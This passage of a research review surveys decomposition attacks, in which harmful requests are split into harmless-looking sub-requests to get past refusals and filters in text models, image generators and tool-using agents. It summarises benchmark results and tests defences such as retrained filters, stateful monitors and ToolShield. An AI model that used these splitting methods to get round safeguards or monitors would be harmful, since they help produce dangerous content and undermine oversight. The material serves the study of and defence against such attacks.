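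The 50 questions are therefore too hard for small open models but not for large ones. In 2025, an attacker with enough computing power to run a model the size of Qwen3-235B would have gained little from GPT-5 on this test, though Gemini 2.5 would still have added 12 points. In *Divide, Consult, Conquer* (September 2026), Russinovich, Bullwinkel and colleagues found that newer guarded models still gave uplift, and that the amount of uplift depended heavily on the weaker model.

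Small differences in the results table mean little. With 50 questions, a score near 50% can have a standard error of up to 7 points if the questions are treated as a sample of those the pipeline might produce. Brown and colleagues report error margins of only about 2 points. As published, GPT-5's lead under decomposition exceeds this uncertainty, but the 1-point difference between the best jailbreak and the trained splitter on Claude 3.5 Sonnet does not. The cybersecurity set has only 15 questions, so its scores are even less certain. Splitting gave less uplift there, partly because the models refused fewer of those questions to begin with.

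The multiple-choice format makes the attacker's job easier, as it did in Glukhov and colleagues' tests. The splitter had access to all four options before writing its sub-requests, whereas someone with a real project would have to think of possible answers, recognise a wrong one and carry out the result.

### What retraining a prompt filter gains

Brown and colleagues also tested how well the prompt filter Llama Guard 3 recognises sub-requests. They counted prompts as unsafe if the attack had produced them from the 50 refused questions, and as safe if it had produced them from WMDP questions, because the strong models do not refuse those. The filter saw one prompt at a time and had to tell which kind of question it came from.

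The filter did only a little better than chance on sub-requests and somewhat better on jailbreak prompts. A map of another model's internal activations showed a similar pattern, with jailbreak prompts close to the refused questions and most sub-requests among the permitted ones.

The researchers then retrained the filter on a fifth of the prompts, both safe and unsafe, from the same attack and the same subject. This is a generous arrangement, because a real provider would rarely have labelled examples from the very attacker it faces. The results were:

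| Prompts | AUC before retraining | AUC after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 0.71 | 0.89 |
| Sub-requests | 0.60 | 0.76 |

Retraining closed about three-fifths of the gap to a perfect score for jailbreaks and two-fifths for sub-requests. Even after training on examples of the attack, the filter recognised sub-requests only slightly better than it had recognised jailbreaks before retraining.

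Retraining on labelled examples can help a filter detect traces of the original question in the sub-requests. A careless splitter might leave in an unusual technical term, or ask for a combination of details that permitted questions seldom need. A filter without this training may miss such traces. GPT-5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused a high share of the sub-requests, which suggests that many of them did contain traces.

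But retraining cannot separate the robot builder's battery question from the cyclist's if the two have the same text. Suppose half of the robot builder's questions contain a trace that never occurs in harmless traffic, and the other half are indistinguishable from what cyclists and winch repairers ask. The best possible filter would rank the first half above harmless questions every time and the second half above them half the time, for an AUC of 0.75, and more training examples would not raise it. The experiment does not show whether 0.76 is close to such a limit or whether a larger guard model could do better.

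The result also doesn't show how the retrained filter would handle a different attacker. A new splitter might leave different traces or fewer of them, and Brown and colleagues trained and tested the filter on prompts from the same source. The harmless prompts were unusual too, since they all came from exam questions about hazardous subjects. Most messages to a chatbot are about other subjects and would be easier to clear, while matched benign requests would be harder.

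The gain matters less when attacks are rare. When one prompt in ten was harmful, a filter that judged prompts separately and was set to catch 90% of the sub-requests was correct in only 16% of its flags. When one in a hundred was harmful, 1.5% of its flags were correct, or about 65 false alarms for each sub-request it caught. Those figures imply that the filter flagged more than half of the harmless prompts. An attacker can make harmful prompts rarer by mixing sub-requests with ordinary questions. Brown and colleagues' remedy was a stateful monitor that judges each user's most suspicious prompts together.

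### The same sub-requests put to eight models

Liao and colleagues tested how much the answering model matters when the splitting and combining stay the same. They collected 600 harmful intents, 50 in each of 12 areas, from bioterrorism to cheating in exams. A version of Qwen2.5-14B with its refusals removed split each intent into five neutrally worded sub-requests and later combined the answers into a plan. Only the answering model changed, and each of the eight models tested in that role received the same 3,000 sub-requests.

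Another language model, Llama 3.1 70B, classified the 24,000 answers. It classed 3.18% as outright refusals, which gave nothing useful, and 7.17% as partial refusals, which declined or withheld something but still gave relevant information. It classed the remaining 89.65% as no refusal.

The 89.65% figure measures how often the models didn't refuse, so it includes vague and mistaken answers. The smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, had the highest rate, at 98.57%. The figure also can't be compared directly with the 48% of sub-requests that GPT-5 answered in Brown and colleagues' test. Brown and colleagues used only biology questions, selected because guarded models refuse them, while Liao and colleagues' intents included many less serious ones.

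GPT-5.2 had the lowest share of answers without any refusal, at 78.97%. It refused partially in 19.23% of cases and outright in only 1.80%. A partial refusal can still give away the information needed. Suppose a service that prohibits help with robots flags the question about motor torque as suspicious. It might decline to help with a robot but then explain, for people with legitimate machines, how the torque depends on the load, the slope and the size of the wheel. The model that combines the answers can discard the refusal and keep the formula.

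This makes refusal rates easy to misread. If GPT-5.2's refusals fell independently across sub-requests, about 69% of its tasks would include at least one full or partial refusal, which would make the model seem well guarded. But only about 9% would include an answer with nothing useful in it. DeepSeek-Chat, a Chinese model, refused less often overall, but its outright refusal rate of 11.07% was the highest of the eight models. Plans built from its answers did comparatively poorly, which Liao and colleagues attribute partly to those refusals. A complete refusal leaves a gap in the attacker's plan, but it would also leave the cyclist without an answer.

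Four language models compared the plans in pairs, without being told which model had supplied the answers, and chose the plan that would help more with the harmful goal. Liao and colleagues counted a win only if at least three judges agreed. In both the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, the judges preferred plans based on the larger models' answers to plans based on the smallest model's. This fits the expectation behind Liao and colleagues' theorem that better models can supply better answers, but the models in a family may also differ in training and safeguards. GPT-5.2 remained competitive despite its refusals.

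The panel of judges was not always reliable. When they compared Qwen3-32B with GPT-5.2, at least three of the four judges agreed on 81% of the intents, but all four agreed on only 20.5%. The kappa statistic, which is 0 when judges agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree, was 0.066. It was higher for every other pair of models but never above 0.43. Most decisions between Qwen3-32B and GPT-5.2 were three to one, so replacing one or two judges might have changed the winner.

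Liao and colleagues also had four judges score each plan separately from 0 to 1 for how specific and convincing it was. GPT-5.2's plans averaged 0.98, the highest of the eight. But plans built from Qwen3-0.6B's answers averaged 0.85, although that model is too small to hold much information about most of the 12 areas. Either the judges gave high scores to text that merely sounded competent, or the combining model added information despite an instruction to use only the answers it received. Depending on the judge, between 69% and 90% of all scores were the maximum, which leaves little room to tell good plans from bad ones.

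The study did not include the comparisons needed to calculate misuse uplift. Liao and colleagues did not send the 600 intents directly to the eight models, so they could not say how many the models would have refused. They also did not report what the combining model could write without any answers. No human expert read the plans, and Liao and colleagues say experts would have to do so before the scores could support claims about real-world harm.

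## Controlled tests on image generators and systems that read images

Images add a second way for harmless parts to form a harmful whole. A user can ask for a picture of two innocent things that are offensive together, attach a harmless question to a harmless photograph, or edit a picture in small steps until it shows something the service prohibits. The model usually combines the parts itself, so the provider can inspect the whole, whereas in the text tests the attacker combined the answers outside the service. Most of these studies therefore test whether a filter can detect a harmful combination when it has all the parts. Many do not test decomposition attacks in the strict sense, because all the parts arrive in one request.

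### Memes and benign confounders

*The Hateful Memes Challenge* (Kiela, Firooz and colleagues, 2020) describes an early test that used memes, which are pictures with a short caption. In one mild example, the caption "love the way you smell today" is a compliment on a picture of roses and an insult on a picture of a skunk.

Their dataset of 10,000 memes pairs many of the hateful ones with a "benign confounder", a version with a minimal change to the picture or caption that removes the hate. For the skunk meme, one could replace the skunk with roses, or keep the skunk and change the caption to a plain remark about how skunks smell. A classifier that reads only the caption must give the skunk and rose versions the same label, so it gets one of them wrong, and a classifier that reads only the picture makes the same error when only the caption changes.

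Half of the test memes were hateful, so guessing would score 50%. The best picture-only classifier scored 53%, the caption-only classifier 63%, and the best model that read both 69%. Trained non-expert annotators scored 85%.

Newer models still perform poorly on memes. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), GPT-4o-mini was the best of several small models on this task, but its F1 score (an average of recall and precision, the share of flags that are correct) for hateful memes was at most 0.62. *Is AI Ready for Multimodal Hate Speech Detection?* (2026) tested models including Gemini 3 on 2,455 memes from X, 4chan and Weibo, and found that adding the surrounding post as context made them less accurate.

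### A harmless question about a harmless picture

Asking how to serve a dish is safe unless the attached photograph shows that the food has spoiled. *Safe Inputs but Unsafe Output* (2024) collected 269 image-text pairs of this general kind, in which neither part is clearly harmful alone. Microsoft's input filter for GPT-4V rated 95% of the pairs safe, and Google's filter for Gemini rated 96% safe. These rates are high partly because the researchers selected inputs that looked harmless.

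The models did poorly too. Human judges rated how 15 models from 2023 and 2024 answered the 167 human-written pairs. GPT-4V did best, with 53% of its answers rated safe, while the median for the others was 24%. Refusals counted as safe, but they were often less useful than a warning, such as telling the cook that the food has gone off.

A model can score well on such a test without combining the picture with the text, because one of them may be enough to get the answer right. *VLSBench* (2024) found that training on text alone was enough for models to do well on several popular image-and-text safety tests. Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations*, found a shortcut in all five public benchmarks they examined. In one, simple colour statistics perfectly separated the safe items from the unsafe ones.

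Their remedy extends the benign confounder. Each group in their test has four cases, made by pairing a safe scene and a hazardous scene each with a request to describe and a request to act. In the dish example, only serving the spoiled food is unsafe. A rule based only on the picture cannot distinguish serving the spoiled dish from describing it, and a rule based only on the text cannot distinguish the spoiled dish from the fresh one, so neither can rank the unsafe case first in more than half of the groups.

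Probes on the activations of two small models did so in 96% and 93% of groups, so the models' internal states contained the necessary information. The probes were much less useful as general filters, as their AUC fell to between 0.48 and 0.67 on other benchmarks.

### Two harmless things in one picture

Image generators can themselves combine harmless concepts into a harmful picture. *When Safe Concepts Become Unsafe* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tests this with a benchmark called TwoHamsters. It contains 51 pairs of concepts that are acceptable separately but harmful together, and 5,851 ordinary prompts that each ask for one of these pairs in a single picture. An attempt succeeds if an image classifier the researchers built for this test judges that the picture contains both concepts and has the harmful meaning.

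FLUX.1, which the researchers ran on their own computers, produced the harmful combination for 98% of the prompts. The older Stable Diffusion 1.4 did so for 41%. Much of the difference came from its failure to follow instructions, since it drew both concepts only 49% of the time. When it did draw both, the result was harmful in 85% of cases. FLUX.1's rate is probably somewhat inflated, because the researchers kept only prompts for which FLUX.1 had already drawn the intended concepts.

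The attack succeeded on 84% of 510 text prompts against OpenAI's GPT-image-2, which the researchers reached through its commercial interface. The rate was 67% when they supplied two harmless pictures and asked the system to merge them, and 30% when they supplied one picture and asked it to add the other concept. Safeguards may not explain the drop to 30%, because only 41% of the edits ended with both concepts in the picture, and the figure was the same for Qwen-Image, which the researchers ran locally. Of GPT-image-2's edits that contained both concepts, 73% were harmful.

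### Checking the prompt and checking the picture

According to *TIDIER* (2026), a paper on defences for image generators, a classifier has nothing to flag until the harmful combination appears in the picture, because neither half is unsafe alone. But a single prompt that names both halves does give a text filter something to work with. Zhang, Liang and colleagues tested both kinds of filter on FLUX.1's harmful pictures and a smaller set of harmless ones. They published recall, precision and accuracy, which together imply the false-positive rates in this table:

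| Filter | What it reads | Recall | Implied false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSFW-T | Prompt | 83% | 35% |
| Q16 | Picture | 53% | 1% |
| LLaVA-Guard | Picture | 47% | 1% |
| PerspectiveVision | Picture | 25% | 1% |
| MultiHeaded | Picture | 21% | 1% |
| Stable Diffusion's safety filter | Picture | 0% | 0% |
| NSFW-T and Q16 together | Both | 92% | 35% |

The prompt filter had the highest recall of any single filter, but it flagged about a third of the harmless prompts. Given 1,000 harmless requests and 10 harmful ones, it would catch about eight of the harmful ones and raise about 350 false alarms. Q16 would catch about five and raise about 13 false alarms. The filters operated at different thresholds, so the table does not show which kind would do better at the same false-positive rate.

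Stable Diffusion's filter caught nothing here because it looks mainly for sexual content. Image classifiers also differ in general quality. In *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (2026), Stable Diffusion's filter agreed with human labels on 59% of 400 generated images, while two other classifiers agreed on 74% and 89%.

Training on harmful combinations raised MultiHeaded's recall from 21% to 91% when the training and test pictures came from the same concept pairs. Recall was 68% on pairs absent from its training, but its published scores imply that about half of its flags on those pairs were wrong. The gain on familiar pairs is plausible because the finished picture contains the whole combination, while a filter that checks one harmless sub-request has no such evidence to learn from. New pairs remain a problem because a joke or a news event can give any two objects a hateful meaning that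 no earlier training picture had.

Another option, concept erasure, removes the concepts from the model. In tests on ten of the pairs, the method that worked best against harmful combinations raised the share the model avoided from 23% to 45%. The model also became worse at drawing unrelated concepts, which appeared correctly in 71% of pictures, down from 89%.

The ranking was different for a larger commercial system. OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0 describes a test with prompts written to produce prohibited pictures, though the requests were not split into harmless parts. An automated grader judged each of 3,112 pictures ten times and found 685 violations. The check on the picture caught 87% of the violations, the check on the prompt caught 77%, and the two together caught 96%. Both checks missed 4% of the violations, compared with about 3% if their failures had been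 independent. Their failures overlapped less than those of many text monitors in Karne's study.

In the product's "thinking mode", the model turns many bad requests into safe ones before drawing. Violations were rarer in this mode but harder to catch. The picture check caught 77% of them, the prompt check 48%, and both together 88%. In either mode, users would still have received prohibited pictures from under 1% of the attempts. *When Memory Becomes a Vulnerability* (2025), which studied attacks spread over several turns, also found that picture checks resisted better than text checks and that combining them worked best.

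OpenAI's test of Images 2.0 gives no false-positive rate, so it doesn't show how often this protection blocks ordinary users' permitted requests. The company's *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025) gives such rates for an earlier image generator. With checks on prompts and pictures, the system wrongly refused about 6% of the permitted requests in a test set. When the chat model could also refuse, that figure rose to 14%, while unsafe results fell only from 4.5% to 2.9%. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026), people create 4 billion images a week with its products, so wrongly blocking 1% would affect about 40 million images a week.

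Checking the picture also takes more computation, because the usual classifiers run only after generation has finished. *InGuard* (2026) describes an alternative that checks the picture while it is being generated and stops early if it is unsafe.

### Pictures built through successive edits

A series of edits comes closer to a decomposition attack. Suppose a service prohibits mean greeting cards. A user could ask for a picture of a park, then add a skunk, a person, and finally a compliment about the person's smell. Each instruction is ordinary, and the card becomes insulting only after the last one.

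Lee, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *UniSAFE*, tested such sequences in a benchmark of 6,802 cases. They started from a description of a harmful result and wrote several routes to it, including a single text request, an edit, a merger of two pictures, and a four-turn conversation. Three language models judged the results, and their average risk ratings closely matched those of human raters (a correlation of 0.96). The attack success rates for three of the systems were:

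| System | Single text request | One edit | Merged pictures | Four turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 26% | 29% | 35% | 31% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 44% | 52% | 44% | 54% |
| OmniGen2 | 56% | 45% | 26% | 17% |

Spreading the request over four turns raised the success rate by 5 points on GPT-5 and 10 points on Gemini 2.5. These gains are much smaller than the jump from 1% to 45% when Brown and colleagues split biology questions for GPT-5, but direct image requests succeeded far more often to begin with. On OmniGen2, an open model, the four-turn request worked much worse, probably because the model failed to follow complicated instructions. The rates are for each service as a whole, so we can't tell from them whether the prompt check or the picture check failed.

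The evidence on image systems is more limited than the evidence on text and agents. Lee and colleagues compared their benchmark with six earlier safety benchmarks, of which one covered editing over several turns and none covered merging pictures. Brown and colleagues measured misuse uplift for text, and Pramod and colleagues scored monitors on whole sequences of agent actions. UniSAFE and TwoHamsters do not measure misuse uplift for images or score monitors on whole sequences of image requests.

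Successive edits give the provider one advantage that split text does not. The user has to supply the current picture with each new instruction, even from a new account, and that picture shows the results of the earlier steps. A filter could recognise the nearly finished card without a record of how the user made it.

That works only if the filter takes the picture into account. *Text-Aware, Vision-Blind* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) paired each of 660 safe and unsafe pictures with nine standard instructions, for 5,940 requests. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image refused 87% of the instructions with a harmful aim, and OpenAI's GPT-image-1-mini refused 82%. These rates differed by less than half a percentage point between safe and unsafe pictures. When an unsafe picture came with a neutral instruction, such as to improve the quality, the systems refused only 24% and 22% of requests, respectively.

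Brightening a violent photograph is not clearly harmful, so some of those approvals may be right. The systems also refused about a fifth of the requests to obscure the unsafe part of a picture, although obscuring it would have reduced the harm. Yang and colleagues recorded only whether a system returned a picture, not whether the picture was harmful.

Newer services may handle edits better. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026) lists a check that examines the uploaded picture and the instruction together to detect malicious edits. The two versions of Images 2.5 showed users a prohibited picture in 1.1% and 1.4% of hostile tests, compared with 1.6% for Images 2.0, but these differences could be due to chance. The card does not report how much the joint check contributed.

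### When the provider cannot check the finished picture

A provider can inspect the final picture only if its own service makes it. Someone could get the skunk picture from one service and add the caption with ordinary editing software. The provider would have only a picture of a skunk to judge, much as the provider of a text model has only the answer about torque. The same happens when the harmful meaning comes from a post that the user later writes around the picture.

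A user who runs the generator locally can avoid the provider's checks. Yang and colleagues compared Alibaba's hosted Qwen image editor with the open model it is based on. The hosted service blocked 7% of the requests, while the local model blocked none. On TwoHamsters, the local FLUX.1 produced harmful combinations more often than GPT-image-2 did, though FLUX.1 was tested on more prompts. An attacker who can run such a model may have little reason to split a request into harmless parts for a guarded service, unless the service can make images that the local model cannot.

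## Controlled tests on agents that use tools

A chatbot's text has no effect until someone uses it, but an agent can use its tools to change a file, a database or an email account, and the change remains after the conversation ends. Li, He and colleagues (2025) note in *STAC* that the harm from such changes can be more immediate than the harm from text, and can be irreversible.

Lasting changes also make it easier to combine the parts of a split task. Suppose a company prohibits help with robots but gives its staff an agent that can edit a shared parts list. Someone asks the agent to add a battery in one session, a motor in a later one, and sensor settings in another. The list now describes most of a robot, although no session had a record of the others. Unlike in the text tests, the attacker doesn't have to combine the parts afterwards.

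*Context-Fractured Decomposition Attacks on Tool-Using LLM Agents* calls the weakness behind this a "provenance gap". Agent systems often keep no record of where a file came from, so a file made in a harmless session can contribute to harm much later, even through a different agent. Attacks that exploited this gap had success rates up to 28.3 percentage points higher than the best earlier attacks. But a saved file also gives the defender something to inspect, as the half-finished picture does in image editing. Someone who read the parts list could recognise the robot without knowing who added each part.

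### The design of DECOMPBENCH

*Hidden in Plain Sight* (Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav, 2026) tested agents on DECOMPBENCH, a set of 253 harmful tasks in a simulated workplace. Its services include a database, a code repository, file storage and a messaging system. Tasks use 2.6 services on average, and 11% involve simulated colleagues who reply to messages. According to *A Browser Extension for Users, a Stress Test for Developers* (Williams, 2026), the National Science Foundation and the Sloan Foundation helped fund the project, which is meant for developers of AI systems.

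The tasks cover eight kinds of harm: data theft, destruction of systems or data, tampering with audit records, harassment, unauthorised access, financial crime, social engineering (manipulating people into helping) and attacks on software supply chains. Audit tampering and financial crime make up nearly half the set.

Older benchmarks contain many harmful tasks that are hard to split cleanly, because the parts still reveal the purpose. Kothamasu and colleagues therefore designed their tasks for splitting from the start, with four criteria:

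- The whole task is harmful.
- It needs several steps that depend on one another.
- Each sub-request is harmless in isolation, and completing all of them completes the task.
- The whole task is too hard for a weak model without safeguards.

The researchers wrote 101 templates by hand, each a graph of abstract steps and the dependencies between them, and filled in the steps from a catalogue of 335 actions that the workplace allows. OpenAI's GPT-4o turned the completed templates into written tasks, and the researchers checked them. GPT-4o also split each task into three to nine sub-requests, given only the task and the workplace. This produced 1,522 sub-requests, or about six per task.

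Seven agents received every task in two forms, once whole and once as sub-requests sent one at a time. The researchers cleared the conversation history after each sub-request to imitate an attacker who uses a different account for each one. Only changes to the workplace carried over between sub-requests, and the researchers reset the workplace before the next task.

Success depended on the state of the workplace afterwards, not on the agent's own report that it had finished. Fixed rules decided three-quarters of the roughly 1,000 checks, such as whether a certain record existed. GPT-4o helped decide the rest, such as whether a document was convincing, and agreed with a human on 91% of a sample of 150. A task counted as complete only if it passed all its checks. These checks provide firmer evidence than the plausibility scores that language models gave to written plans in Liao and colleagues'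 test.

### Fewer refusals and easier steps

The table gives the percentage of tasks on which each agent refused at least once and the percentage it completed in full:

| Agent | Refused, whole | Refused, split | Completed, whole | Completed, split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 88.3 | 5.7 | 0.0 | 68.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 90.4 | 6.2 | 0.0 | 68.1 |
| GPT-5 | 92.9 | 9.1 | 0.0 | 64.4 |
| GLM-5.3 | 89.7 | 5.5 | 2.8 | 53.0 |
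| GPT-5.6-sol | 93.7 | 16.6 | 0.0 | 48.2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.4 | 14.6 | 0.0 | 42.7 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 23.8 | 1.8 | 15.7 | 32.0 |

Six of the seven agents refused 88.3% to 96.4% of the whole tasks but only 5.5% to 16.6% of the split ones. They completed at most 2.8% of the whole tasks, compared with 42.7% to 68.3% of the split ones.

The seventh agent, Qwen3-Coder-30B, is a small model that refused few tasks in either form, but it completed twice as many when they were split. Fewer refusals explain only part of the increase. The agent completed about 21% of the whole tasks it did not refuse, and at that rate the drop in refusals would have raised its overall score from 15.7% to about 20%. The remaining 12 points probably come from the steps being easier than the whole task, since an agent that receives one clear instruction at a time has less to plan. In the text tests, by contrast,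 splitting made the work harder. The larger gains of the other six agents presumably also come from both fewer refusals and easier steps, and comparing harmless tasks in whole and split form would help separate the two effects.

No agent completed a task on which it had refused a sub-request. An attacker who wants information can often guess the answer to a refused question, but when an agent refuses an action, the record isn't written or the file isn't sent. However, GPT-4o wrote all the sub-requests in advance, while a real attacker could reword the refused one or carry out that step by hand.

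Agents failed most of the remaining split tasks because they made mistakes, such as sending a malformed command or entering the wrong values. Only 2.8% to 32.1% of the split tasks that an agent did not complete included a refusal. No single cause accounted for more than 30% of any agent's errors. When GPT-5-mini failed because of a mistake, its first mistake came in the last third of the sequence 57% of the time, after it had carried out much of the task.

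The newer and larger models did worse in this test, although better agents should make fewer such mistakes. GPT-5.6-sol's completion rate on split tasks was 20 points lower than GPT-5-mini's, and Claude Opus 5's was 25 points lower than Claude Haiku 4.5's. Kothamasu and colleagues attribute this to overthinking, based on their reading of the transcripts. The larger models also refused more often, which could account for up to 11 of the 20 points for OpenAI's models and up to 8 of the 25 for Anthropic's. Stronger safeguards may therefore explain part of the difference.

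To check the fourth criterion, the researchers gave the whole tasks to a version of Llama 3.1 8B with its refusals removed. It refused none of them and completed none, so an attacker with only this model would have a reason to seek help from a stronger one. But the researchers did not give Llama the sub-requests. It might have been able to complete some of the tasks that way, so the result does not establish the misuse uplift.

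As in the text tests, the uplift seems to depend on which open model the attacker can run. On split tasks, GPT-5-mini scores 36 points higher than Qwen3-Coder-30B but only 15 points higher than GLM-5.3, a much larger open model that needs more expensive hardware. Removing GLM's remaining refusals might narrow the gap further.

### What a filter gains from six chances

Kothamasu and colleagues also gave the sub-requests to three guard models, one at a time and without the task they came from. Llama Guard 4 labelled 97.3% of them benign, Granite Guardian 4.1 97.0%, and Qwen3Guard 96.5%. A human annotator agreed with each model on 95% to 99% of a sample of 150. The researchers ran this test to confirm that the sub-requests were harmless in isolation, but the results also show that a prompt filter would catch few of them.

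A filter that flags 3% of sub-requests will flag something in more than 3% of tasks, because each task contains about six sub-requests. If the flags are independent, the probability that all six pass is 0.97⁶, or 83.3%, so the filter would flag at least one sub-request in 16.7% of tasks.

Assuming that flags are independent makes little difference to the upper limit on the share of tasks flagged. A 3% flag rate over 1,522 sub-requests gives about 46 flags. If each fell in a different task, 18% of the 253 tasks would be flagged. The share would be lower if the flags clustered in a few tasks.

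Even if a provider could link the six sub-requests, a flag on any of them would not help distinguish attackers from other users if the filter also flags 3% of ordinary requests. Six unrelated requests from one person would then produce at least one flag in 16.7% of cases, the same rate as for an attack. Blocking every flagged request would interrupt about one in six attacks and the same share of ordinary six-request jobs.

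Kothamasu and colleagues do not report how often the guard models flag ordinary requests. If the rate were 1%, 5.9% of ordinary groups of six requests would contain at least one flag. A flag would then be weak evidence of an attack and a poor basis for action. If one group in every 1,000 were an attack, the provider would face about 350 false alarms for each attack it caught. Because counting flags adds little, a monitor has to use what the requests have in common.

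### When the agent can read the earlier steps

An obvious remedy is to let the agent keep its memory. *Unsafer in Many Turns* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026), first published in February, presents MT-AgentRisk, a benchmark in which the whole sequence takes place in one conversation. The benchmark has 365 harmful tasks, nearly all from existing collections, for agents that use a browser, a command line, a file system, a database or the note-taking service Notion. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rewrote each task as a sequence of two to seven messages, averaging 3.2.

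Only 30.4% of these sequences are decompositions. The others leave the harmful task intact and make it less conspicuous, which is closer to rewording. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the agent, attacks succeeded about 69% of the time for the decompositions and 73% for the rest, a difference within the margin of error.

The table gives success rates for the six agents in the study, as percentages. The last column adds ToolShield, the researchers' defence:

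| Agent | One request | Several messages | Several messages with ToolShield |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 25 | 40 | 21 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 45 | 72 | 22 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 55 | 78 | 54 |
| Seed 1.6 | 63 | 73 | 36 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 65 | 79 | 60 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 76 | 85 | 55 |

On MT-AgentRisk, spreading the task over several messages raised the success rate by 16 points on average, far less than splitting did for most agents on DECOMPBENCH. Kothamasu and colleagues ran three of their agents on both benchmarks, so different agents do not explain the gap. Spreading MT-AgentRisk's tasks over several messages cut GPT-5-mini's refusals from 46% to 24% and raised its completions from 33% to 49%. On DECOMPBENCH, splitting cut its refusals from 88% to 6% and raised its completions from 0% to 68%.

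These results fit Brown and colleagues' finding that splitting helps most when a model would refuse the direct request. DECOMPBENCH's whole tasks are more plainly harmful and its sub-requests less so. Li, He and colleagues raise a related criticism, that individual steps in MT-AgentRisk can remain openly harmful. In their own test, every step before the last had to look harmless, and the attack succeeded in 91% of cases on average across eight agents. But the test supplied the earlier steps as history, so the agent had to decide only about the last one. The attacker could try up to three times and had detailed knowledge of the tools and stored data, which an outsider usually would not have.

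*MOSAIC-Bench* (Steinberg and Gal, 2026) tested the role of memory more directly by giving nine coding agents 199 sequences of three routine engineering tickets. Together, the tickets in each sequence could leave a security flaw in a web application. Each ticket went to a new session, and only the code carried over. The finished application had a working flaw in 53% to 86% of sequences, depending on the agent, and the agents refused only twice. When the researchers asked four of the agents directly for the flaw, those agents produced it in at most 20% of cases.

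Steinberg and Gal then let the agents keep the conversation across all three tickets. The success rate fell by 23 points for GPT-5.3, 15 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 10 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 2 for GPT-5.4, while the Gemini and Kimi agents hardly changed. The paper says that memory closed about half of the gap between split and direct requests at the median, but its figures for these four agents work out to between 4% and 35%, so most of their gap remained.

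Inspecting the accumulated code worked better. Gemma 4 E4B, a small open model, caught 88% of the flawed applications when the researchers told it to review the combined changes as an attacker would. It also flagged 4.6% of 608 ordinary code changes from real projects. A security flaw is a defect whatever its author intended, so it is easier to find in the combined code than a false invoice that looks like all the others.

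### ToolShield and what it costs

ToolShield gives the agent short written instructions about how its tools can cause harm. When a developer adds a tool, the agent reads the documentation and writes test cases, including some that combine the new tool with existing ones. It then runs the tests in an isolated environment, summarises what happened and writes the instructions from the results. The instructions stay in the agent's context after deployment, so the model needs no retraining.

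ToolShield reduced the success rate by 30 percentage points on average, but between 21% and 60% of the attacks still succeeded. On a sample of 100 tasks, it cut Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate from 88% to 15%. LlamaFirewall, an open-source system that filters both prompts and actions, cut the rate only to 85%. A separate language model that reviewed the agent's whole record at each step cut it to 16%, and combining that model with ToolShield cut it to 7%. Consistent with DECOMPBENCH's guard labels, the defences that helped most used the sequence of steps or knowledge of the tools, not just the wording of one message.

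The lessons cost between $0.16 and $1.06 each to produce, depending on the model. The total for all six models was $338, about two-thirds of which paid for the simulated runs. When used, the lessons add roughly 2,500 to 6,000 tokens to the agent's context. Using them cost $0.66 for the 100 tasks, compared with $1.22 for the reviewing model and $1.86 for both.

ToolShield's effect on ordinary users is less certain. On 170 harmless tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded 95.3% of the time without ToolShield and 94.1% with it, and refused none in either case. But those were general tasks, not matched benign requests. The agent also completed all ten borderline tasks that Li, Yu and colleagues tried, but ten is too few to rule out a substantial rate of wrongful refusals.

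Another group, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), found a smaller benefit when they retested ToolShield on MT-AgentRisk with six open models of 8 to 32 billion parameters (*Representation Transitions Reveal Emerging Safety Risks in Multi-Turn LLM Agents*). ToolShield reduced attack success from 84% to 55%, and the agents went ahead with 91% of harmless conversations. Wang and colleagues counted an attack as successful whenever the final reply was not a refusal, so their rates include attempts that failed for technical reasons. The smaller models may also have written poorer lessons. The researchers' own monitor, which tracks changes in the model's activations over the conversation, reduced attack success to 25%, with false alarms on 12% of harmless conversations.

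Attackers who adapt to the agent's replies are harder to stop. Li, He and colleagues found that ToolShield worked better against such attackers than defences that relied on a fixed safety prompt, but they still judged it insufficient.

ToolShield's lessons about sequences also depend on the agent seeing the earlier steps. In DECOMPBENCH, each session contains one sub-request, so the agent would have to find those steps in the workplace. Kothamasu and colleagues did not test any defences, and MT-AgentRisk's results cannot show how well ToolShield would work under those conditions.

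### Simulated offices and one splitting model

All these tests were run in simulated environments. DECOMPBENCH's workplace has no real staff who might notice an altered record, no bank that might query a payment and no access rules beyond those the researchers set up. But a real attacker can take more time and repair an agent's mistakes. Kothamasu and colleagues cite the 2025 espionage campaign that used Claude Code as evidence that the threat is real, but their completion rates do not predict how often such a campaign would succeed.

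DECOMPBENCH also relies heavily on GPT-4o, which wrote the tasks, split them and helped judge a quarter of the checks. A different splitter might leave more or fewer traces of the task's purpose. Li, Yu and colleagues have some evidence that people can also split tasks effectively. When four security experts divided 100 tasks by hand, Claude Sonnet 4.5's completion rate rose from 39% to 93%. With ToolShield, it fell to 18%.

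Neither benchmark lets the attacker respond to what the agent does. *TACT-Bench* (2026) points out that MT-AgentRisk uses predetermined sequences. DECOMPBENCH's sub-requests are also fixed in advance. The measured rates may therefore understate what a persistent attacker could achieve.

Kothamasu and colleagues ran the three smallest agents three times each but, to save money, ran GPT-5, GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and GLM-5.3 only once. For a score near 50% on 253 independent tasks, the standard error is about 3 points. It is probably larger here because many tasks share a template. Splitting requests raised the share of completed tasks from almost none to about half, which is far more than this error could explain. The 5-point difference between GLM-5.3 and GPT-5.6-sol could be due to chance, so the ranking of the large agents is much less certain than the effect of splitting.

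## What has been observed in deployed services

Nobody has published how many tasks attackers split on live services or how many of those succeeded, figures that researchers have in a controlled test. The public evidence comes mainly from a company's account of one campaign it stopped, logs that attackers left behind, and covert tests by the US government. This evidence concerns real products and often real attackers, but the attackers seldom relied on splitting alone.

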